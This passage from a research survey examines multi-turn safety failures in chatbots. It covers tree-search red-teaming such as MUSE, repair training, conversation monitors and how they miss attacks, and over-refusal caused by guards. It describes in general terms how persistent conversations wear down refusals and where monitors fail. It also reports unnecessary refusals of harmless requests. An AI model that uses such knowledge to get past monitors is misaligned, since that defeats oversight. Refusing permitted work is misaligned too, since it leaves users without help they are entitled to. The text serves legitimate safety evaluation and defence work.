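| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The first-reply figures are uncertain because each combination has only 20 first replies, two from each of ten trees. With so few replies, a score of 100% is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. This uncertainty is much too small to explain the later decline.

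These percentages fall between the two kinds of risk defined earlier. They don't apply to ordinary users, because the simulated user always pursued a harmful goal. But they are averages over all the sampled paths, not just those with the most effective messages. A tester who could choose her path through one of these trees would almost certainly reach an unsafe reply. The percentages also understate how many conversations went wrong at some point. With Gemma and the medical request, 85% of conversations had an unsafe reply at the last turn, so at least 85% had one somewhere in the conversation.

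While the assistant's replies became less safe, the user's messages generally became safer. After 30 to 40 messages, the classifier labelled about half or more of the user's messages safe. A filter that checks only the latest user message would therefore have less to flag while the assistant was failing more often. Salmani and Lewis caution that a message labelled safe may still pursue the harmful goal indirectly.

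They suggest that the assistant's earlier concessions make later ones more likely, but their experiment can't separate this from the effects of length or repetition. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the history matters. Changing the earlier turns while keeping the final question the same changed whether the model answered it safely. The experiments used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones. Still, the result supports judging a message by the earlier turns that led to it.

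The study by Salmani and Lewis shows that a safe first reply is a poor guide to later ones when the user persists. It doesn't show that harmless-looking openings are dangerous, because every conversation began with a harmful request. Two requests are too few to estimate how common this decline in safety is, and Salmani and Lewis present the study as a proof of concept.

Relying on a single classifier is a more serious limitation. If Llama Guard 4 is more likely to label a reply unsafe after a long hostile transcript, some of the decline comes from the classifier. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that context may influence its labels, and they leave tests with other classifiers and human reviewers to future work. The same model also played both the user and the assistant, and a different user model might have applied more or less pressure.

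Finally, two samples per turn will often miss a model's rarer replies. This has little effect on the averages, since the trees contain thousands of replies, but even a full tree can omit the worst reply a model would give at a given point.

### False alarms

Many innocent conversations begin the same way as a harmful one. Someone who asks how a door lock works may be planning a burglary, but is far more likely to be locked out, curious or writing a detective story. If 1% of the conversations that begin with this question turn harmful, blocking the question turns away 99 innocent people for every harmful conversation it prevents.

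Research on online arguments shows that it is hard to predict from a conversation's opening how it will end. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) introduced the task of predicting, from the first exchange, whether a civil discussion will end in a personal attack. Its models and human annotators misjudged some discussions that looked likely to turn hostile but remained civil because someone stayed calm or made amends.

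Looking ahead can reduce such errors. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) describes a system applied to discussions from Change My View, a Reddit debate forum. When the system estimates that an attack is likely, it simulates ten possible next comments. If at least eight would bring the estimate below the alarm threshold, the system waits for the real comment before deciding whether to raise an alert.

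Waiting reduced false alarms from 34.3% of civil discussions to 26.7%. Overall accuracy stayed at 70.9%, because the system also caught fewer of the discussions that ended in an attack, 68.4% instead of 76.1%. When Kim and colleagues averaged the risk over the simulated comments instead, false alarms rose slightly, to 36.2%. The simulations therefore helped the system decide when to wait, but didn't improve its estimate of the risk. Each simulation covered only the next comment, so it couldn't show a discussion that takes longer to recover.

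People were more patient than the system. Kim and colleagues asked nine volunteers to read discussions one comment at a time and raise an alert when they expected an attack. By their second round, the volunteers raised false alarms on 15.6% of civil discussions but caught only 55.6% of the attacks. On the same sample, the system without waiting raised false alarms on 36.2% of civil discussions.

Half of the discussions in these tests ended in an attack, which makes the systems look more useful than they would be where attacks are rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 100 ends in an attack. In 10,000 conversations, the system that waits would raise about 68 correct alerts and 2,643 false ones, or 39 false alerts for each correct one. Without waiting, the ratio would be 45 to 1. Lookahead helps, but an alert like this is still a poor reason to end a conversation.

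Simulations can also cause false alarms. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025), which predicts attacks by generating possible continuations, reports that a common fault is writing a turn for the wrong speaker. In a safety search, this mistake could attribute a user's threat to the chatbot and make a harmless opening look dangerous. A developer should read the simulated conversations behind a high risk estimate before acting on it.

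Estimates of the false-alarm rate for chatbots vary widely. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports rates from 0% to 20% for several detectors tested on about 1,000 ordinary conversations. Each detector's threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the harmful conversations in a separate benchmark. One detector's rate rose from 11.6% to 20.0% when its threshold came from a reworded version of that benchmark. These figures may underestimate false alarms in general use, because the test left out conversations containing words associated with unsafe content, and innocent conversations with such words are the most likely to trigger a detector.

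Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, tested the harder cases. They simulated conversations for 146 harmless scenarios that sound sensitive and counted unnecessary refusals by GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model. In most of these tests, a second model watched for harm and gave GPT-5-mini a warning when it found any:

| Safeguard | Scenarios with unnecessary refusals |
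|---|---|
| None | 18 (12.3%) |
| Guard checks the user's messages | 78 (53.4%) |
| Guard also checks the chatbot's replies | 25 (17.1%) |
| Monitor trained to follow the whole conversation | 22 (15.1%) |

A guard that checked only the user's messages, even with the earlier conversation available, caused refusals in more than half of the harmless scenarios. Checking the replies as well avoided most of these refusals but gave less protection. In scenarios with a harmful goal, GPT-5-mini gave harmful help 14.4% of the time without a guard, 6.1% when the guard checked only the user's messages and 11.4% when it also checked the replies. The scenarios were chosen to sound sensitive, so refusals would be much rarer in everyday use.

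Signals from inside a model don't remove the problem either. Li and colleagues note in their work on state-dependent failures that innocent technical discussions and creative writing also produce little of the internal activity associated with refusing. A detector that treats low levels of this activity as a sign of danger would therefore flag many harmless conversations.

A simple calculation shows when blocking an opening is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the conversation will turn harmful despite the chatbot's later refusals, H the cost of that harm and B the cost of turning away an innocent user. Blocking is better than answering only if

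p × H > (1 − p) × B

If p is 1%, blocking is justified only if the harm is more than 99 times as bad as turning away an innocent user. That may be true of help with a weapon but is unlikely to be true of a rude remark. Here p should be the risk with the service's actual users, including the few who mean harm. Using the tester's maximum instead would justify blocking almost anything.

The chatbot also usually has options other than blocking. It can answer the opening and check later replies more carefully, since any harm is still several turns away. It can also ask why the user needs the information. If being asked is a tenth as bad for an innocent user as being refused, and asking prevents the same harm, then asking is justified when the harm is only about ten times as bad as a refusal. In practice, asking prevents less harm because a user with bad intentions can lie.

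How much a mistaken refusal harms the user depends partly on whether the model becomes helpful again after the user explains a harmless purpose. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures this. If it does, the user only has to send one extra message. If the model keeps refusing, the user gets no help in that conversation, so the developer should require a much higher risk before the chatbot refuses an opening.

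## Using tree search to test and repair a model's safety in long conversations

A developer who finds one harmless-looking opening that leads to an unsafe reply will want to find and close similar paths. Searching for them is a form of red-teaming, authorised testing that tries to make a model behave unsafely so that its developer can repair the fault. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the tester got a reply that a judge rated unsafe.

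### Why testers search

Sending each harmful request only once, with no earlier conversation, finds few faults. In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five models this way using HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and the attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time on average. When their program could hold a conversation first, the average rose to 37.8%.

But a tester faces the same difficulties as a planner. The number of possible conversations multiplies with every turn, and feedback comes late, so when a conversation fails to produce an unsafe reply, the tester can't tell which earlier messages to change.

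Asking a language model to write many test conversations doesn't solve this, because they tend to be similar. Tree search can help because it uses results from late in a conversation in scoring the early turns, and its exploration bonus sends some simulations to moves it has rarely tried. As in planning, the search still depends on having the right moves on its list.

### How much the search contributes in MUSE

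In MUSE, the state is the conversation so far and a move is the tester's next message, written by a language model. The reward is 1 if the judge, GPT-4o, rates the tested model's answer to the harmful request as unsafe, and 0 otherwise. The search uses UCT and stops each conversation after five exchanges. On HarmBench, it succeeded on 78.5% of requests with Qwen2.5-7B, 44.5% with Llama-3-70B, 36% with Llama-3-8B, 24% with GPT-4o and 6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five models are now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

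The best earlier multi-turn method had an average success rate of 20.9%, but it used different moves and a different model to write the messages, so MUSE's lead over it doesn't show that tree search is better. Yan and colleagues removed each of the three types of move in turn, which lowered the success rate on Llama-3-8B from 35.8% to between 29.1% and 30.7%, but they didn't test the moves without the search.

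The search may have contributed little to the results, because most successful tests needed few model calls. For every model except Claude, a successful test took between 5 and 12 calls on average. Each exchange needs at least two calls to the tested model, one for its reply and one for the safety check, so 12 calls cover at most six exchanges, or slightly more than one full conversation. If the figures count every call, most successes came when the tree held almost no earlier results to guide the search. Tests of Claude took 26 calls, enough for two or three conversations, so search may matter more for models that are harder to break. A comparison with a version that picks moves at random, using the same number of calls, would settle whether the search helps.

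### Repairing the turns before the failure

Ordinary safety training corrects the unsafe reply itself. MUSE's defence also corrects earlier replies that made the unsafe one more likely. For each turn in the tree, it computes

risk = Q / N

Here Q is the total number of simulations through that turn that ended unsafely, not an average as in earlier sections, and N is the number of all simulations through it. If five of eight simulations ended unsafely, the risk is 5/8, or about 0.63. The defence marks a turn as high-risk when this share exceeds a threshold. Yan and colleagues give the threshold as 5, but a share cannot exceed 1, so the value they used is unclear.

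The share is unreliable after a short search because it is based on few visits. A turn may be labeled "high-risk" only because it came before an unsafe reply. Requiring a minimum number of visits would help here too.

For each marked turn, a language model writes a safer version of the reply. The training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one reply over another in the same context. The loss for each pair is

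−log σ( β log [π(safe) / π₀(safe)] − β log [π(unsafe) / π₀(unsafe)] )

π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability before training, σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly changes in probability count. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.4 and training makes the safe reply twice as likely and the unsafe one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.45. "Unsafe" here includes replies at marked turns that are harmless in themselves.

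The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench before and after training. The last two columns cover multi-turn test methods from other research groups.

| Model | Training | MUSE's search | Outside method 1 | Outside method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 36.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| | Ordinary DPO | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| | MUSE | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | None added | 44.5 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
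| | Ordinary DPO | 7.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| | MUSE | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 78.5 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| | Ordinary DPO | 54.5 | 20.0 | 38.5 |
| | MUSE | 47.5 | 16.5 | 14.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from preference training of either kind. MUSE's version did better in all nine comparisons, but usually by very little. HarmBench has 200 requests, so the difference between 3.5% and 1.5% is four requests, which could easily be chance. Even the seven-point difference for Qwen is only 1.4 times its standard error. The only large gain was for Qwen against the second outside method, where the rate fell to 14.5% instead of 38.5%. Correcting earlier turns probably helps, though the extra training examples might explain some of the benefit. Training on the same number of randomly chosen earlier turns would show whether the risk scores pick out the right ones.

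The training conversations all came from searches of Llama-3-8B. Training on them repaired the larger Llama model almost as well as Llama-3-8B, but Qwen still failed on nearly half of the requests. Developers should therefore search the model they want to repair, since a search of a different model may not find the same failures.

### The risk of refusing too much

The model that writes MUSE's safer replies is given the harmful request the tester was working towards, but the model in training receives only the conversation so far, which may look exactly like an innocent one. It could therefore learn to be guarded with everyone who asks the same early question.

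Yan and colleagues didn't test how often a model refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects. They measured mathematics, knowledge and general conversation, and most scores changed little. The conversation score for Llama-3-8B fell from 7.14 to 6.71 out of 10, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 6.96.

Results for another system suggest that the omission matters. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences, including STAIR, which learned from preference data produced by a tree search over reasoning steps. STAIR lowered the average success rate of seven multi-turn test methods from 74.9% to 31.4%. But it fully answered only 53.1% of harmless requests that sound sensitive, compared with 93.0% for the undefended Llama-3.1-8B. STAIR's search didn't cover conversations, so this is only indirect evidence about MUSE.

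Miah and colleagues' system, TRACE, avoided the trade-off. Before each reply, the model writes out an innocent and a harmful interpretation of the conversation, scores both, and decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or decline. Its training included harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. The average attack success rate fell to 14.5%, while the model still fully answered 93.3% of the harmless requests. TRACE doesn't use tree search, but a developer who repairs a model with search data could also add harmless conversations to the training.

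### Search as a source of data for a safeguard

A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and train a separate safeguard to check its conversations. This requires many examples of unsafe conversations, which are scarce. *LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used tree search to produce such examples for chatbots that accept images.

Huang and colleagues started their search from 348 harmful goals. The state includes images as well as text. A judge scores the risk from 1 to 5, and the program rescales the score to between 0 and 1. Unlike MUSE's reward, this score gives partial credit, so the search can use conversations that nearly reached the goal. They kept several paths for each goal where they could, because different paths expose different faults. Filtering left 756 unsafe conversations, which people then labelled.

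The safeguard, LLaVAShield, judges the user's side and the chatbot's side separately and explains each decision. In the test set, it caught 91.8% of the conversations where the user's side was unsafe and 87.6% of those where the chatbot's side was unsafe. GPT-5-mini caught 60.6% and 64.3%. Llama Guard 4, the classifier used in the conversation-tree study, caught 7.6% and 17.1%, but those rates may not apply to that study because it used only text and other kinds of requests.

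LLaVAShield raised no false alarms on the user's side, but the test made this easy. The safe conversations came from a different dataset than the unsafe ones, so LLaVAShield could have learned to tell the datasets apart. Nearly every model in the comparison, including very weak ones, also raised few or no false alarms.

LLaVAShield did less well on VLGuard, an outside benchmark of images and text. It caught 98.7% of unsafe items, but the published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 35% of the safe ones. GPT-5-mini caught 76.8% of unsafe items and, by the same calculation, wrongly flagged about 2% of safe ones. The safe examples used to train a safeguard should come from the same process as the unsafe ones, so that it learns where the boundary between them lies. Search could supply these safe examples too, since every tree also contains conversations on the same subjects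 that stayed safe.

### Monitors that warn before the unsafe reply

LLaVAShield judges a conversation as it stands. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAST, which tries to forecast whether a conversation will become unsafe. After each exchange, RECAST estimates the probability that the first unsafe reply will come one, two or three turns later, or not within three turns. It warns when the total probability for the next three turns passes a threshold. It makes these forecasts without simulating any conversations, having learned from 10,000 recorded or generated ones, half of them harmful, and adds only about 0.05 seconds per turn.

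RECAST warned of 88.3% of failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, and raised false alarms in 12.3% of harmless conversations. The averages hide large differences:

| Conversations | Failures it warned of (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three turns or fewer | 79.4 | 5.3 |
| Eight turns or more | 93.2 | 19.3 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 77.1 | 4.5 |
| Privacy violations | 94.3 | 24.6 |

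A single threshold therefore gives the lowest detection rate for chemical and biological harm, where a missed failure may do the most damage. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 raised overall detection from 85.7% to 91.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 9.8% to 18.6%. A developer could set a lower threshold for the most serious harms and a higher one for the rest.

RECAST gave much less protection in live tests than its detection rate suggests. If it had stopped 88.3% of failures, the average attack success rate would have fallen from 71.5% to about 8%. The rate fell only to 45.9%, or to 40.4% with a second safeguard checking the replies. Two of the four test methods in the live tests were absent from the training data, and a live tester may also change course after a warning, whereas a recorded conversation is fixed. The chatbots tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, were also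 old. Even so, developers should judge a monitor by how much harm it prevents in live tests.

The monitor in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* adds up risk instead of forecasting it. It tracks how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the chatbot is refusing less often. A small network combines these signals.

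Its results depended heavily on the wording of the benchmark. With a threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful conversations, one version raised false alarms in 0.8% of matched harmless ones. After the researchers rebuilt the benchmark with more varied wording and retrained the network, the rate rose to 42.5%. Another version, trained to ignore the type of threat, had a rate of 17.5% on the reworded benchmark.

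New types of risk were even harder for the monitor to detect. The researchers tested it on each of three types in turn, after training it on the other two. It ranked harmful conversations above harmless ones 100% of the time for one type, 45% for another and 0% for the last, where chance would give 50%. In the last case, the harmless conversations were about famous historical figures and mentioned more recognisable names than the harmful ones, which the monitor treated as a sign of leaked personal information.

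Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier that reads the whole transcript, is a simpler approach and did better than the special monitor. It ranked conversations correctly 99.2% of the time on the reworded benchmark and 99.7% on a test with harmful conversations written by people, where the special monitor scored 91.9%. Llama Guard 3 scored 99.6% on the benchmark but only 69.5% on the human-written test. Developers should therefore compare any new monitor with a good general classifier, using conversations that people wrote.

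### What a sound test report states

An attack success rate means little unless readers know how many tries the tester had. Miah and colleagues tested TRACE with a method that sends single messages and can try again. The method succeeded with 11.7% of requests within three attempts, 21.7% within five and 38.3% within ten. Testers should therefore plot success against the number of attempts or model calls, and state whether the curve was still rising when the test ended.

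Miah and colleagues also calculate the effort per success by dividing the average effort per request by the success rate. Suppose a tester uses five exchanges per request and succeeds 80% of the time before a repair, then uses ten and succeeds 20% of the time afterwards. The effort per success rises from 6.25 exchanges to 50, an eightfold increase. For TRACE, the increase ranged from 3.1 times to 122 times, depending on the test method. The report should give the result for each method, because an average would hide the one against which the repair helped least.

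The judge's errors also need to be in the report. In MUSE, GPT-4o agreed with people on 88.8% of 500 replies, using the cut-off that gave the highest agreement on those same replies. On new replies, agreement would probably be slightly lower. If the judge catches a share s of unsafe replies and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, the true rate can be estimated from the measured rate m:

true rate = (m − f) / (s − f)

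With s at 90% and f at 10%, a measured rate of 36% corrects to 32.5%. A measured rate of 1.5% corrects to a negative number, which is impossible. So f must be much lower for the repaired model, perhaps because plain refusals are easy to judge. People should therefore check the judge separately on replies from before and after the repair.

As with a planner's judge, searching makes false positives more common. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe replies has about a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50 safe replies, so people should read all the conversations that count as successes, or a random sample if there are too many.

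The report should name the model that played the tester. When Yan and colleagues used a smaller tester against the same model, the success rate on another set of requests fell from 22.2% to 15.4%. The report should also give the tested model's exact version, its standing instructions and any separate filters, because a developer may change all of these without changing the product's name.

Raw counts help readers catch mistakes. Huang and colleagues report that they tested each model on 60 harmful goals, with success rates of 73.77% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 98.21% for GPT-4o. Neither percentage is possible with 60 goals, but they match 45 out of 61 and 55 out of 56, so the models may not have been tested on the same goals.

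To measure how many faults a search has found, a tester can group the unsafe conversations by the earliest turn at which a safer reply would have prevented them, and report the number of groups. The number of unsafe conversations is a poor measure because one repair might prevent 100 of them if they all pass through the same early reply. A search that is still finding new groups is incomplete, even if its success rate is high.

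The developer should run a new search against the repaired model, because replaying the old conversations only tests whether it now handles those exact conversations safely. The new test should include requests and test methods that were not used in training. Miah and colleagues held out 120 of their 300 harmful requests and two of their seven methods. TRACE lowered the success rates of those two methods from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%, which is good evidence that its effect extends beyond the training examples. The developer should also report the refusal rate on harmless conversations, preferably long ones, since most benchmarks for refusals of harmless requests use single messages.

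### Dual use and what to publish

A search that finds unsafe paths for a developer can also find them for someone who wants the harmful material. That person needs only one path, so each discovery helps them more than it helps the developer, who has to repair most of the paths. But the developer can search before release, with more computing power and access to the model's training.

Yan and colleagues publish their code and edited prompts, and cut harmful details from the conversations they print. Miah and colleagues replace the chatbot's reply with a refusal wherever their labels call for one, and plan to release the conversations only for research, with controlled access. The second approach is safer because it gives other defenders useful training data without the harmful answers. Access controls are still necessary because the tester's messages remain in the data.

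The search algorithm has been public since 2006, so keeping it secret would achieve little. Most of the risk lies in the list of moves, the prompts and the complete successful conversations. A public report can omit these and still give the search budget, the success rates, the judge's errors and the broad types of harm. The affected developer needs the full conversations. Independent evaluators need enough access to repeat the test, because otherwise nobody outside the company can check that a repair worked.

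If a company runs its own model, telling it about a fault before publishing reduces the risk, because the company can repair the model first. This works less well for open-weight models, because people who have already downloaded the old version can keep using it. A fault may also affect models that nobody tested. Failures found in Llama-3-8B were useful for repairing Llama-3-70B, which suggests that the two share weaknesses, so a tester should also consider warning the developers of related models.
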